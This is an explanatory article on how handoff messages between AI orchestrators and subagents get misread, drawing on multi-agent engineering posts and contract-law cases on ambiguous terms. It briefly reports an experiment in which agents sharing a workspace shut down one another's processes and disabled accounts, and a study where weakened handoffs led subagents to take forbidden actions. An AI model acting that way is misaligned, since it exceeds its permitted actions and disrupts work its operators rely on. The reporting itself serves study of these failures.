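# Ambiguity and misunderstanding in natural language handoffs between AI agents

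## What a handoff message is and how it can be misread

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program, and acting on the results, often over many steps. Everything the agent reads and does is added to its context, the text the model works from when it answers, which grows unwieldy on a long task. Developers therefore often split the work between several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns each part to a subagent with its own context, and combines the results. To assign a part, the orchestrator writes a handoff message on the spot, usually a few sentences of ordinary prose.

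A handoff message can fail because its words have two readings or because it leaves out something the subagent needs. The subagent may also disregard a clear instruction. Clearer writing does little to prevent this last failure, so it is better not to class it as miscommunication.

### How a task travels

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because its documentation describes handoffs in detail. When a user makes a request in the main conversation, the orchestrator compares the work with a short description of each available subagent and decides whether to delegate. If it decides to delegate, it calls a tool whose input includes the handoff message, a string of text. Users can require a particular subagent, but Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says the orchestrator still writes the message.

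The subagent then starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* describes the string as the only content that the orchestrator passes on, and advises including file paths, error messages and earlier decisions in it. The subagent also has its own standing instructions, the definitions of its tools and, in most cases, the project's file of house rules. It does not have the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the results of the orchestrator's tool calls. Two built-in subagents, one for searching and one for planning, also start without the house rules, so Anthropic tells users to restate any rule these subagents must follow, such as ignoring a certain folder, when delegating.

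From there the subagent usually works alone. It may go through dozens of files, but its intermediate steps stay in its own context. Only its final message returns to the orchestrator, which may condense it again before the user reads anything. One exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. An orchestrator can also send corrections to a running subagent, and some subagents have a tool for messaging other agents. But none of them has the main agent's tool for asking the user questions.

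*RobotUse* (2026), a paper on agents that operate robots, contains a compact formal version. A handoff there consists of a subgoal $g_i$, its constraints and the relevant context. If $H_i$ is the orchestrator's history before the handoff and $h^{(i)}$ the subagent's local history, then

$$H_{i+1} = H_i \oplus (g_i, \rho(h^{(i)})),$$

where $\rho$ turns the local history into a report and $\oplus$ appends the handoff and the report to what the orchestrator already has. Whatever $\rho$ omits, the orchestrator never receives. Both agents in this system run on the same model, so when they understand a sentence differently, the likeliest explanation is what each had in its context, since neither is the better reader.

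Ordinary software tools have stricter interfaces than subagents. A tool has a schema, a fixed list of fields with the type of value each may hold, and a program can reject a call that lacks a required field. A subagent typically receives only a prompt from the orchestrator. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as both the strength of delegation and its risk, because everything depends on how well the orchestrator describes the task. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, instructs orchestrators to make every subagent prompt self-contained. An orchestrator can easily fall short of this because it writes with the whole conversation in its context, where a phrase like "the agreement" is already complete. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes how, in search tasks, information that the orchestrator does not explicitly communicate can be lost in the handoff.

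### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and gaps

Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, and the ambiguity is lexical when it lies in a single word, such as "bat". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example in which two agents understand the word "stable" differently. After a power cut, the agent managing the grid tells the agent writing public announcements that a substation is now stable. In the engineering sense, this means the substation is out of immediate danger but still too fragile for a full load. The second agent takes it to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

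Syntactic ambiguity arises when the words in a sentence can be grouped in more than one way. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) gives the example of a requirement that aircraft raise an alert if they are non-friendly and have an unknown mission or might soon enter restricted airspace. A friendly aircraft heading for restricted airspace raises the alert if "non-friendly" applies only to the unknown mission condition, but not if it applies to both conditions. Referential ambiguity arises when a pronoun or name could refer to more than one thing. In another of the paper's examples, "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could refer to the trucks or the roads.

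Vagueness differs from ambiguity. A vague word has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "bald", which has one meaning but no sharp boundary. A handoff that asks for "recent complaints" is also vague. "Recent" has only one sense here, but the subagent has to choose a cutoff date, and another subagent might choose a different one.

A message is underspecified when, even with its context, it does not settle what the receiver should do. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish this from ambiguity. Ambiguity is a property of the language itself, whereas underspecification depends on both the words and the context, so a request can be underspecified in one context and complete in another. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests,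 and the agent pays the overdue tickets. It could equally have rejected the requests, notified the user or asked what to do. The instruction left that choice open; the agent did not pick the wrong dictionary sense of "handle". She and colleagues are concerned with requests from people to agents, but the definition applies even more strongly to handoffs, because the receiving agent's context differs from the sender's. The same sentence can be fully specified for the orchestrator that writes it and underspecified for the subagent that receives it.

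A gap is a question that matters to the task and that the message doesn't answer. If one agent tells another to "set the counter" (a phrase from Reid and colleagues), the value to set it to is a gap. If there are two counters, "the counter" is also a referential ambiguity. Gaps are one source of underspecification, and ambiguities that the context doesn't resolve are another. Gaps are probably harder for the receiving agent to notice, since a sentence with a piece missing often reads as complete. Reid and colleagues warn that language models may invent the missing details, where a person would be more likely to ask.

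Readers often don't notice ambiguities. Berry and colleagues use the term "unrecognized disambiguation" for a reader who takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. They describe a specification under which pumps must stop if the water in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level that matters could be the average, median, root mean square or minimum over those seconds. The engineers assumed it was the minimum without realizing they had made an assumption. In a tank with large, fast waves, the level keeps dipping below the mark, so the pumps keep running even when the water is dangerously high. Berry and colleagues admit that they had read the sentence the same way, because the text didn't mention waves.

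### The Northgate request

An invented example shows how these faults combine. A purchasing manager writes to an orchestrator: "Find out whether Northgate's late deliveries this year breach our 2025 supply agreement. Do not contact them." The orchestrator writes to a subagent that can search the company's files and send email: "Look into Northgate's late deliveries and report any breach." This looks like a passable summary of the job.

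The files, however, cover two companies called Northgate. Suppose that Northgate Packaging makes cartons and signed a supply agreement in 2025, while Northgate Haulage moves goods under an older contract. The name "Northgate" is referentially ambiguous. The manager's message used it too, but the words "our 2025 supply agreement" made clear which company was meant. The orchestrator kept the name and dropped those words, so its message to the subagent is underspecified. A subagent that opens the first matching folder may investigate the wrong company.

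"Late" is a subtler case, because it may mean after the date the supplier promised when it confirmed the order or after the date the contract requires. Suppose the manager's company placed an order on 3 February, Northgate Packaging promised the cartons for 20 February, and the agreement allows thirty days, which runs to 5 March. The cartons came on 27 February, a week late by the promise but six days early by the contract. The two readings give opposite answers, so for the subagent the effect is that of an ambiguity, even if a strict linguist might say that "late" has a single meaning (after the due date) and that only the due date varies with context. The word is also vague, since it is unclear whether a lorry that arrives at ten past six on the last permitted day is late. The orchestrator did not create the ambiguity, since it copied "late" from the manager. But the manager had named the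 agreement as the standard, and without that a subagent could easily treat a missed promise as the breach.

The message also leaves out which year's deliveries to check and which agreement to check them against. "Any breach" is broader than the original question and might include short quantities or damaged cartons.

The worst omission is the ban on contact. This is purely a gap, because the handoff contains no wording about contact for the subagent to misread. If the subagent emails Northgate to ask for delivery records, which would be a sensible step in most investigations, it is not being disobedient, as it would be if the handoff had included "Do not contact Northgate". *AppSci-Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction, with separate labels for a detail that the orchestrator had but did not pass on, a detail that it never obtained, and a subagent that "was told and still erred".

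Prohibitions seem to weaken easily in handoffs even when they are not lost entirely. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave models office tasks with a condition that had to hold before some action, such as a security approval before a document left the company. One model call correctly identified the missing approval, a second wrote a handoff, and a third, without the full policy, chose what to do. When the handoff stated the condition directly, the third call never took the forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the condition, and the forbidden action followed in 31.9% of cases. Often the handoff still mentioned the condition but no longer presented it as binding. In one illustration, it calls the approval a formality. The Northgate equivalent would be "the client would rather not involve the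 supplier at this stage".

Sun and colleagues also replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, with the full condition restored, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. These rates depend heavily on how readily the receiver acts on the message. The receiving model was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat mere caveats as obstacles. When the experimenters prompted it to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6% on the same unrepaired handoffs. A subagent that has only the handoff to go on is closer to the model told to treat it as authoritative, at least for a rule as specific as the manager's.

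The faults may not show up in the final report either. The subagent might report that Northgate made eleven late deliveries and is in breach. A reader couldn't tell from that sentence which Northgate the subagent investigated, which date it counted from, or that it wrote to the supplier to find out.

The orchestrator could have written: "Check whether Northgate Packaging's deliveries since 1 January missed the dates required by our 2025 supply agreement. List separately any that missed only the date Northgate promised. Do not contact Northgate." This fixes every fault named so far except the vagueness of "late", but it is still incomplete. The subagent can't tell from it whether it may phone the carrier, or whether a delivery counts as on time if half the cartons came a week later. The manager's message didn't settle these points either, and settling every such point would take a message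 longer than the requested report.

Contract law is a useful comparison because lawyers have long dealt with this difficulty. Berry and colleagues compare contracts with software specifications because both have to direct someone's conduct in advance, mostly in ordinary language. They note that ambiguity does more harm when nobody can question the author, and that a will is the extreme case. Contract law has canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for choosing between readings when two parties understand the same words differently. Because no contract covers everything, it also has default rules, which supply a term when the parties have said nothing. The parallel is imperfect, if only because contracting parties have separate interests and can sue, while an orchestrator and its subagent are supposed to serve the same user. But the two sets of rules match the two faults in the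 Northgate message. To decide what "late" means, a court would start from the words of the agreement, but it would need a default rule for a point the agreement never mentions.

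## Anthropic's research system and the argument over splitting work

The faults in the invented Northgate message also turned up in a working product, the research feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant. One agent plans the research and several others carry it out, as Anthropic described in a June 2025 engineering post, *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Anthropic had noticed that details go missing between agents, and it responded by writing better handoff messages. Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, had noticed the same problem. Its post that month, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, advised developers to avoid needing handoff messages by not dividing work in this way.

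### The research system

The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, breaks a question into facets and starts a subagent for each. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* explains that the subagents search independently and in parallel, then return condensed findings for the lead agent to merge. Anthropic has also published prompts for such research agents. The prompts tell the lead agent to leave all substantial information gathering to the subagents but to write the final report itself, according to jc-aiwiki's *Anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*. A separate agent then adds the citations.

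In 2025 the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. ToolHalla's *Single Agent vs Multi-Agent* (2026) reports that this setup outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on complex research tasks, and Glasp's *Agents as Teammates* attributes the figure to Anthropic's internal evaluations. Both models are now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

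It is also unclear how much of the gain came from splitting the work. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) as a single agent on an equivalent task. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 15 times, without a baseline. A single agent that read as much might have closed some of the gap, though it would have had to fit it all into one context.

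### A brief in four parts

At first the lead agent gave its subagents very short instructions. In the example from Anthropic's 2025 post, subagents researching the semiconductor shortage covered different periods, and some duplicated one another's work.

Without a date, "the semiconductor shortage" is referentially ambiguous, because it could mean the one that stopped car factories in 2021 or a later one. The duplication is a separate fault. A subagent can understand its instruction perfectly and still repeat another's search, because the message omits the other subagents' assignments. Using one model for all the subagents probably makes the duplication worse. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of a model in similar situations tended to act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code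 the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent state an objective, an output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task in every handoff.

The objective should remove ambiguity. A subagent told to "find out why carmakers ran short of chips in 2021" is unlikely to research the wrong decade. The output format specifies what the subagent should return, and it also helps the lead agent catch mistakes. If the subagent must list causes with a date and a source for each, the lead agent can see from the dates whether it researched the wrong period. Naming the tools and sources settles what counts as evidence. Otherwise one subagent may rely on company filings and another on news reports, and the lead agent may mistake a difference between sources for a difference in the facts. The limits reduce duplication by marking where each subagent's part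 ends. Prohibitions also belong there, such as the purchasing manager's ban on contacting Northgate.

In addition to these four items, the published prompts require relevant background, key questions, suggested starting points and guidance on source quality. Teaching slides from UT Austin add a budget, a rule for when to stop and a check for accepting the result.

Headings of this kind make an omission easier to notice, but an orchestrator can still fill them in badly. It could write "Northgate" under the objective and leave the subagent to guess which company. Longer briefs don't necessarily prevent duplication either, because they can still leave out what earlier subagents tried. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), an orchestrator assigned competition mathematics to 141 subagents, which had to write proofs that a computer could check. It gave each several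 paragraphs of proof strategy, but on the hardest problems, many subagents still worked on the same difficulty without a fundamentally new approach.

### Cognition's objection

Cognition's argument applies even to well-written briefs. An agent makes decisions after it receives its instructions, and the orchestrator can't state those decisions in advance.

Walden Yan, a cofounder of Cognition, illustrated this in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), with a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and another draws the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second produces a bird from some other game. Both have followed the main agent's instructions, but each has made an unstated decision about visual style that the other never learned of. In ordinary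 programming, the decision might be which interface to call. The main agent could add "in the style of the original" to its instructions, but it would also have to think of the bird's size, its speed and everything else the two halves must agree on.

Yan first recommended that subagents see everything the main agent saw and the full trace of what it did, including the files it examined and the answers it received. Even this doesn't help two subagents that run at the same time, because neither has a record of the decisions the other is making. Yan therefore preferred to run agents one after another, each with full knowledge of the previous agent's work, or to use one agent throughout.

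With this approach, the accumulated context on a long task eventually exceeds what the model can handle. Cognition trained a special model to compress it, but compressing it requires the same judgment as writing a handoff message, namely what the next agent needs to know. Copying the context to parallel subagents also multiplies the number of tokens to process. If an orchestrator copies 60,000 tokens of context to five subagents, they start with 300,000 tokens in total, most of which may be irrelevant to their parts of the task.

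A handoff can include more than a bare message without including the full trace. The handoff tool in *Building an internal agent* passes a prompt together with files that the main agent selects. In the Northgate case, the orchestrator could have attached the supply agreement and forwarded the manager's seventeen-word request verbatim, including its ban on contact. For the game, an agent could settle the style before the work is divided and record it in a file that both subagents read. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends a similar approach for software, in which one subagent writes a specification to a file and the next builds from it. Recording decisions in advance works only for those that someone foresees, but these probably include the most damaging ones.

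Later evidence supports Cognition's concern about dividing information between agents. In one of its 2026 experiments, Anthropic distributed the facts about a choice, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These agents were equals in a discussion, so the figures don't carry over directly to an orchestrator and its subagents, but they suggest that agents often fail to pass on or act on decisive facts.

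Cognition softened its position in a 2026 follow-up which, according to eChai Ventures' summary, allows extra agents to research or review as long as only one agent writes. Cognition's objection therefore no longer covers most of what Anthropic's research system does, because subagents that only read can't build incompatible parts of a product. They can still return contradictory findings, as Yan had pointed out, and the main agent must then choose between them without having seen the evidence.

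Cognition's products have moved further from its 2025 post, whose title no longer describes what the company sells. Cognition now advertises in *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* that Devin splits a big task across parallel agents and manages them. In November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which supervise teams of Devin agents for days or weeks. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that a customer can ask for an Android version of an iPhone app, and the Bot will divide the work and assign the parts. The Bot also remembers context across weeks and contacts a person when it needs a decision, so Cognition has not gone back to relying on a short message alone.

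### Tools and peers

By August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were making a different distinction, between agents that can treat each other as tools and agents that have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. They found that agents work together efficiently in the first case, where each takes a well-defined prompt and returns a response or a finished piece of work, and struggle in the second. A research subagent with a four-part brief is close to a tool, while two agents that share a half-built game are more like peers.

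Anthropic tested the second situation on a much larger scale than Yan's example. It gave swarms of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a shared forum and a shared code repository. All the games were bad. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared work and had a high rate of accepted changes. Assigning roles, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference. A chief executive may give the agents a hierarchy, but they still lack defined inputs and outputs.

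Agents that share a workspace can disrupt one another's work when their briefs leave out information. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they shut down one another's processes and disabled accounts. In most runs with older models, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A sentence in each brief about the other two assignments would have prevented the false assumption, although the three goals would still have been incompatible.

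Peers did better at finding security flaws, where one agent's mistake doesn't ruin another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search. For comparison, it ran independent agents, each assigned a section of code. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Roughly half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to focus on. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Strict limits on a task therefore prevent duplication but also keep agents away from discoveries that the orchestrator didn't expect.

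### Folding subagents into one agent

In October 2026 Anthropic advised many of its business customers to use fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, until their systems resembled their organisation charts. In comparisons across several such deployments, a single agent with "skills" (instructions it loads only when needed) frequently produced better work than the subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One reason, according to Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), is that every handoff is a summary and loses something.

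The customers are anonymous, and Cornelißen treats the guidance as partly advertising because it points readers to Anthropic's own migration aids. Other results also favor single agents on cost, though less clearly on quality. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a single agent wrote reports about three times faster than a multi-agent system and at about half the cost. Engineers preferred the single agent's report in one scenario and the multi-agent system's in the other.

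Merging subagents can also introduce faults. In one case that Cornelißen describes, a support agent became faster after the merger but began to answer a question about a delivery date without looking the date up. The lookup had been a fixed step when a separate subagent handled shipping. Anthropic therefore recommends merging one subagent at a time and running each test task several times, since one regression appeared in only one of two runs.

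### The case for keeping subagents

The strict separation that causes gaps is also the reason to use subagents. Models tend to perform worse as irrelevant material fills their context. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that must look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The order history is more than 2,000 tokens long, but the agent needs perhaps 50 to 100 of them. A subagent can read the history and return only the order's status and date. This handoff is short and safe because the orchestrator can specify exactly what the subagent should return.

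Missing context can help a reviewer. The history of the agent that wrote the code includes every compromise it made, according to the UT Austin slides, and the agent may carry its assumptions into the review. Anthropic suggests using a reviewer that has not seen the earlier discussion, which is the opposite of sharing full traces. The reviewer still needs precise instructions. A subagent told to "make sure it works" may run one or two tests and declare success, so Anthropic advises telling it to run the full test suite and report all failures.

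Delegation can also keep an agent from doing too much. *BOAD* (2025) compared single agents with a hierarchy on software repairs. The single agents often wrote very long patches that went beyond the fault, or missed some of the places that needed changes. When a subagent first located the fault, the patches were shorter and more complete. In a minority of cases, the hierarchy relied on unchecked output from a subagent and failed where the single agent succeeded.

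Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks grow longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore. The overhead of coordination can also be reduced. When the software company Cursor had old and new swarms of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch, better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost, according to Lin (2026) in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*.

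How much an orchestrator gains from subagents may depend on whether it gives them resources as well as instructions. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build a server for running a language model and scored them by income per hour of graphics processor (GPU) time. When the experimenters required them to use subagents, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave its subagents a GPU along with their tasks, so they could test what they wrote. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the GPU work for itself and assigned individual components and settings to 18 subagents, which produced a set of patches when the server needed a redesign.

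## Raffles v. Wichelhaus and the chicken case: how courts settle ambiguous words

Agents will sometimes read the same word in two ways, however a system divides its work. Judges face this problem when a buyer and a seller agree on the wording of a contract and later discover that they meant different things by it. In one well-known case, a contract for a cargo of cotton used a name that belonged to two ships, much as "Northgate" belongs to two companies. In another, the parties to a contract for frozen chicken disagreed about the meaning of an ordinary noun, "chicken", which has a broad sense and a narrow one.

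### Two ships called Peerless

In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a case in the Court of Exchequer, Raffles had agreed to sell the buyers 125 bales of cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships named Peerless sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. Raffles offered cotton from the December ship. The buyers refused it and, when Raffles sued, replied that they had meant the October ship. By some accounts, the price of cotton had dropped steeply in between, which would have given the buyers a motive to escape the deal.

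No witness testified, because Raffles's lawyer, Milward, filed a demurrer, arguing that the buyers' story would be no defence even if it were true. He said the ship's name mattered only if the vessel sank, which would end the contract, so cotton from any Peerless would do. Chief Baron Pollock objected that this was like saying a seller could fulfil a contract for goods in one warehouse by delivering goods from another. Milward also argued that the buyers couldn't use outside evidence to contradict a written contract that was good on its face.

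Mellish, for the buyers, answered that the contract seemed clear until one learned of the second ship. Lawyers call this a latent ambiguity, which comes from facts outside the document, and Mellish argued that it allowed the court to hear evidence of what each side had meant. If they had meant different ships, there was no *consensus ad idem* (agreement on the same thing) and so no contract. The judges stopped Mellish there and ruled for the buyers without giving reasons.

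The linguist Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, presents "no consensus ad idem" as the court's conclusion, but the phrase was Mellish's. The court decided only that the buyers' story, if true, was a good defence. It did not decide which ship Raffles had in mind when making the contract, whether other cotton traders would have taken the name to mean one particular ship, or whether the buyers could have sued Raffles for failing to deliver from the October ship.

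Schane thinks the result would have been different if one ship had been famous. Someone who wins a raffle for a voyage on the QE2 can expect the ocean liner, even if the organiser owns a motorboat with the same name. The two Peerlesses were equally obscure, so the name alone gave no reason to prefer either.

### What is chicken?

Almost a century later, a Swiss company ordered frozen chicken in two sizes from a New York wholesaler. The larger birds were stewing chickens, which are older and tougher, and the buyer sued. Judge Friendly (1960) wrote in *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp*, "The issue is, what is chicken?" The buyer claimed the word meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying, the seller claimed it meant any chicken of the agreed weight and quality, and dictionaries gave both senses.

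The judge first looked at the contract, which was for 75,000 pounds of larger birds at $33 per hundred pounds and 25,000 pounds of smaller ones at $36.50. Nothing in it ruled out stewing chicken. Because "chicken" was ambiguous, the judge then turned to outside evidence. According to Schane, the parties had corresponded in German before the sale. The buyer said it had deliberately used the English word "chicken" because it believed this meant a young bird, whereas the German *Huhn* covers both a *Brathuhn* for roasting and a *Suppenhuhn* for soup.

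The buyer also called three witnesses to show that poultry traders used "chicken" in the narrow sense, but one of them admitted to writing "broiler" when ordering a broiler. The seller was new to the business and said it knew of no such usage. Casebriefs' *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp* explains that anyone relying on a trade usage against a newcomer must show that the newcomer actually knew of it, or that it was so well known that a court can infer knowledge. The seller's witnesses included the operator of a New Jersey processing plant, who said that everything except a goose, a duck and a turkey was a chicken. The seller also pointed out that nobody could buy young birds at $33.

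The evidence was fairly even. As the plaintiff, the buyer had to prove that the contract used the narrow sense, and it lost because it couldn't.

Schane thinks it mattered that the broad sense of "chicken" includes the narrow one. A stewing hen is still a chicken, so the buyer received something the words covered. Schane expects the court would have found no valid agreement if the buyer had ordered toy chickens and received frozen hens. An orchestrator that asks for "the supplier's contracts" but means only the current ones is in the Swiss buyer's position, since expired contracts are contracts too. As the plant operator advised, it has to specify the category it wants.

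### Whose meaning prevails

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, condenses the decisions of American courts into numbered rules called the Restatements. Judges often follow them, although they aren't statutes. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts covers misunderstandings in section 20 and interpretation in sections 200 to 203.

Section 200 defines interpretation as finding the meaning of a promise or agreement. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) distinguishes it from "construction", in which judges supply a term that the parties left out. Section 201, which appears in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, starts with the case where both parties attached the same meaning to a term. That meaning holds, even if it looks odd to an outsider. If Raffles and the buyers had both used "Peerless" as a nickname for some third ship, their contract would have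 been for cotton from that ship.

If the parties attached different meanings, the outcome depends on what each knew, or had reason to know, about the other's. A person has reason to know something if a reasonable person with the same information would have worked it out. Applied to the two ships, sections 20 and 201 give these results:

| Buyers, who meant the October ship | Seller, who meant the December ship | Result |
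|---|---|---|
| Had no reason to know the seller's meaning | Knew or had reason to know the buyers' meaning | Contract for October cotton |
| Knew or had reason to know the seller's meaning | Had no reason to know the buyers' meaning | Contract for December cotton |
| Had no reason to know the seller's meaning | Had no reason to know the buyers' meaning | No contract |
| Knew the seller's meaning | Knew the buyers' meaning | No contract |
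| Had reason to know the seller's meaning | Had reason to know the buyers' meaning | No contract |

Actual knowledge of what the other party means counts for more than a careless failure to realise it. If Raffles knew the buyers meant the October ship, while the buyers merely should have realised Raffles meant the December one, the contract is for October cotton. The difference in meaning must also be material. If both ships had docked on the same day with identical cotton, neither side could have used the ambiguous name to escape the contract.

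The Restatement's illustrations include a version of the chicken sale in which there is no contract, as in the Peerless case. Schane defends the actual decision on the grounds that Judge Friendly, unlike the judges in 1864, had evidence about negotiations and trade usage. That defence is weaker than it looks, since the evidence was about even and the burden of proof decided the case. In both cases the party that sued lost. But if the court had found no contract in the chicken case, the Swiss buyer might have been able to return the birds and recover its money.

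### Evidence from outside the text

Under section 202, a court reads words in light of all the circumstances and gives great weight to the parties' main purpose if it can identify one. It reads a document as a whole, together with any others from the same transaction. Words have their ordinary meaning, or their technical meaning if the deal is in a technical field, unless the parties showed a different intention. According to the official comment in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, the court tries to put itself in the parties' position when they made the contract. It may consider facts that only one party knew, if the other had reason to know them.

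The parties' behaviour is also evidence. Lawyers distinguish between course of performance (how the parties have acted under this contract), course of dealing (how they acted under earlier contracts with each other) and usage of trade (what people in the business generally do). A court first tries to read these as consistent with the express terms. If it can't reasonably do so, section 203 ranks express terms highest, then course of performance, then course of dealing, then usage of trade. A New York statute uses the same order.

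Suppose a contract is simply for monthly deliveries of "chicken". Under earlier contracts the seller always sent broilers, and the trade uses "chicken" to mean broilers, but the buyer has accepted two deliveries of stewing hens without complaint. Those deliveries outrank the earlier contracts and the trade usage, so the seller may send stewing hens for the third delivery too. If the contract had been for "broilers", that express term would normally have prevailed, unless the buyer's silence amounted to a waiver.

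The ranking gives more weight to evidence close to the particular deal, which a subagent usually lacks. A subagent with a fresh context has no record of earlier tasks from the same orchestrator, unless someone has written the relevant points into its standing instructions or the project's files. It has the express words of the handoff and a broad knowledge, from training, of how people use such words. If a purchasing department has always used "late" to mean past the supplier's promised date, a subagent that hasn't been told this will probably fall back on the more general usage.

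Courts disagree about when to consider evidence from outside the contract. Under the plain-meaning approach, a judge who finds a complete written contract clear from its text alone does not consider outside evidence. Under the contextual approach, the judge looks at the circumstances before deciding whether the words are clear. By a 2009 count, thirty-eight American states followed the plain-meaning approach and nine followed the contextual approach, which is also the Restatement's.

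The two approaches give different results when words look clear but the parties used them in an unusual way. Suppose two traders have always counted only working days, and their contract allows "thirty days" for delivery. A plain-meaning judge would probably count thirty calendar days, while a contextual judge would hear evidence of their habit. The plain-meaning approach makes disputes cheaper and more predictable, and it prevents a party from claiming a convenient private meaning after prices have moved. Schane prefers the contextual approach because people who draft a contract can't foresee every sense of a word or know every ship with a given name.

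A subagent that relies only on the handoff message interprets it as a plain-meaning judge interprets a contract, by the words alone, whatever its developer would prefer. The usual argument against considering private meanings has little force here because the orchestrator gains nothing by misrepresenting what it meant. Its earlier conversation is therefore good evidence of its meaning, and the main reason to withhold it is the extra processing needed to read it.

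### Five canons

Of the canons of interpretation that judges use, five are especially common:

- Read the text as a whole. If one clause requires "prompt" delivery and another allows thirty days, delivery within thirty days is prompt.
- The specific governs the general. If a contract allows thirty days for all goods but two days for milk, the milk must arrive in two days.
- *Expressio unius*: mentioning one thing excludes others. If a lease allows a tenant to keep a cat or a goldfish, the tenant may not keep a dog.
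- *Ejusdem generis*: general words after a list cover only things of the same kind. "Cars, lorries and other vehicles" includes vans but probably not aeroplanes.
- Read an ambiguous term against its drafter. If an insurer's policy could either cover or exclude a burst pipe, the policy covers it.

A judge may decline to follow a canon. In the chicken case, the buyer argued from the contract as a whole that the smaller birds could only be young, so "chicken" had to mean young birds in both sizes. Judge Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for two sizes of apples with a different kind for each size.

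The canon of reading ambiguous words against the drafter assumes, more plainly than the other rules do, that the parties have opposed interests. Clark, in *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, applies it to offers, promissory notes and insurance policies, in each case against the party who used the words. The American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* places it under "Considerations of Fairness and the Public Interest". An insurer might profit from an unclear exclusion, and the canon removes that profit. An orchestrator has no such profit to lose, so a subagent that read the handoff against it could hurt only the user.

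An older *Treatise on the Law of Contracts* proposes a narrower rule based on fault. Someone who should have noticed that their offer was ambiguous must accept the reader's reasonable interpretation, unless the reader should equally have noticed it. This rule transfers better to agent handoffs because it can help a developer decide whether to correct the orchestrator's instructions or the subagent's, though it doesn't reveal what the user wanted.

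*Expressio unius* only partly applies to handoffs between agents. When parties bargain over a list, each has reason to insist on the items it wants, so an omission is informative. But an orchestrator may just list the first examples it comes up with. If it asks a subagent to "check the invoices and delivery notes", it probably doesn't mean to forbid checking the order confirmations, which could show what date the supplier promised. However, a subagent given a list of files it may edit should not assume that it may edit others, because wrongly editing a file usually does more harm than wrongly leaving it alone.

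The other three canons depend mainly on how people ordinarily write, and they should work as well between agents with a shared goal as between rivals. But they need text to work on, and a one-sentence handoff contains little.

### Reading a principal's instructions

The closest legal match to delegation is agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. The person acting is the agent, and the person giving the instructions is the principal. For example, an employee who buys supplies for a company is its agent. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, whereas a buyer and a seller may each pursue their own interests.

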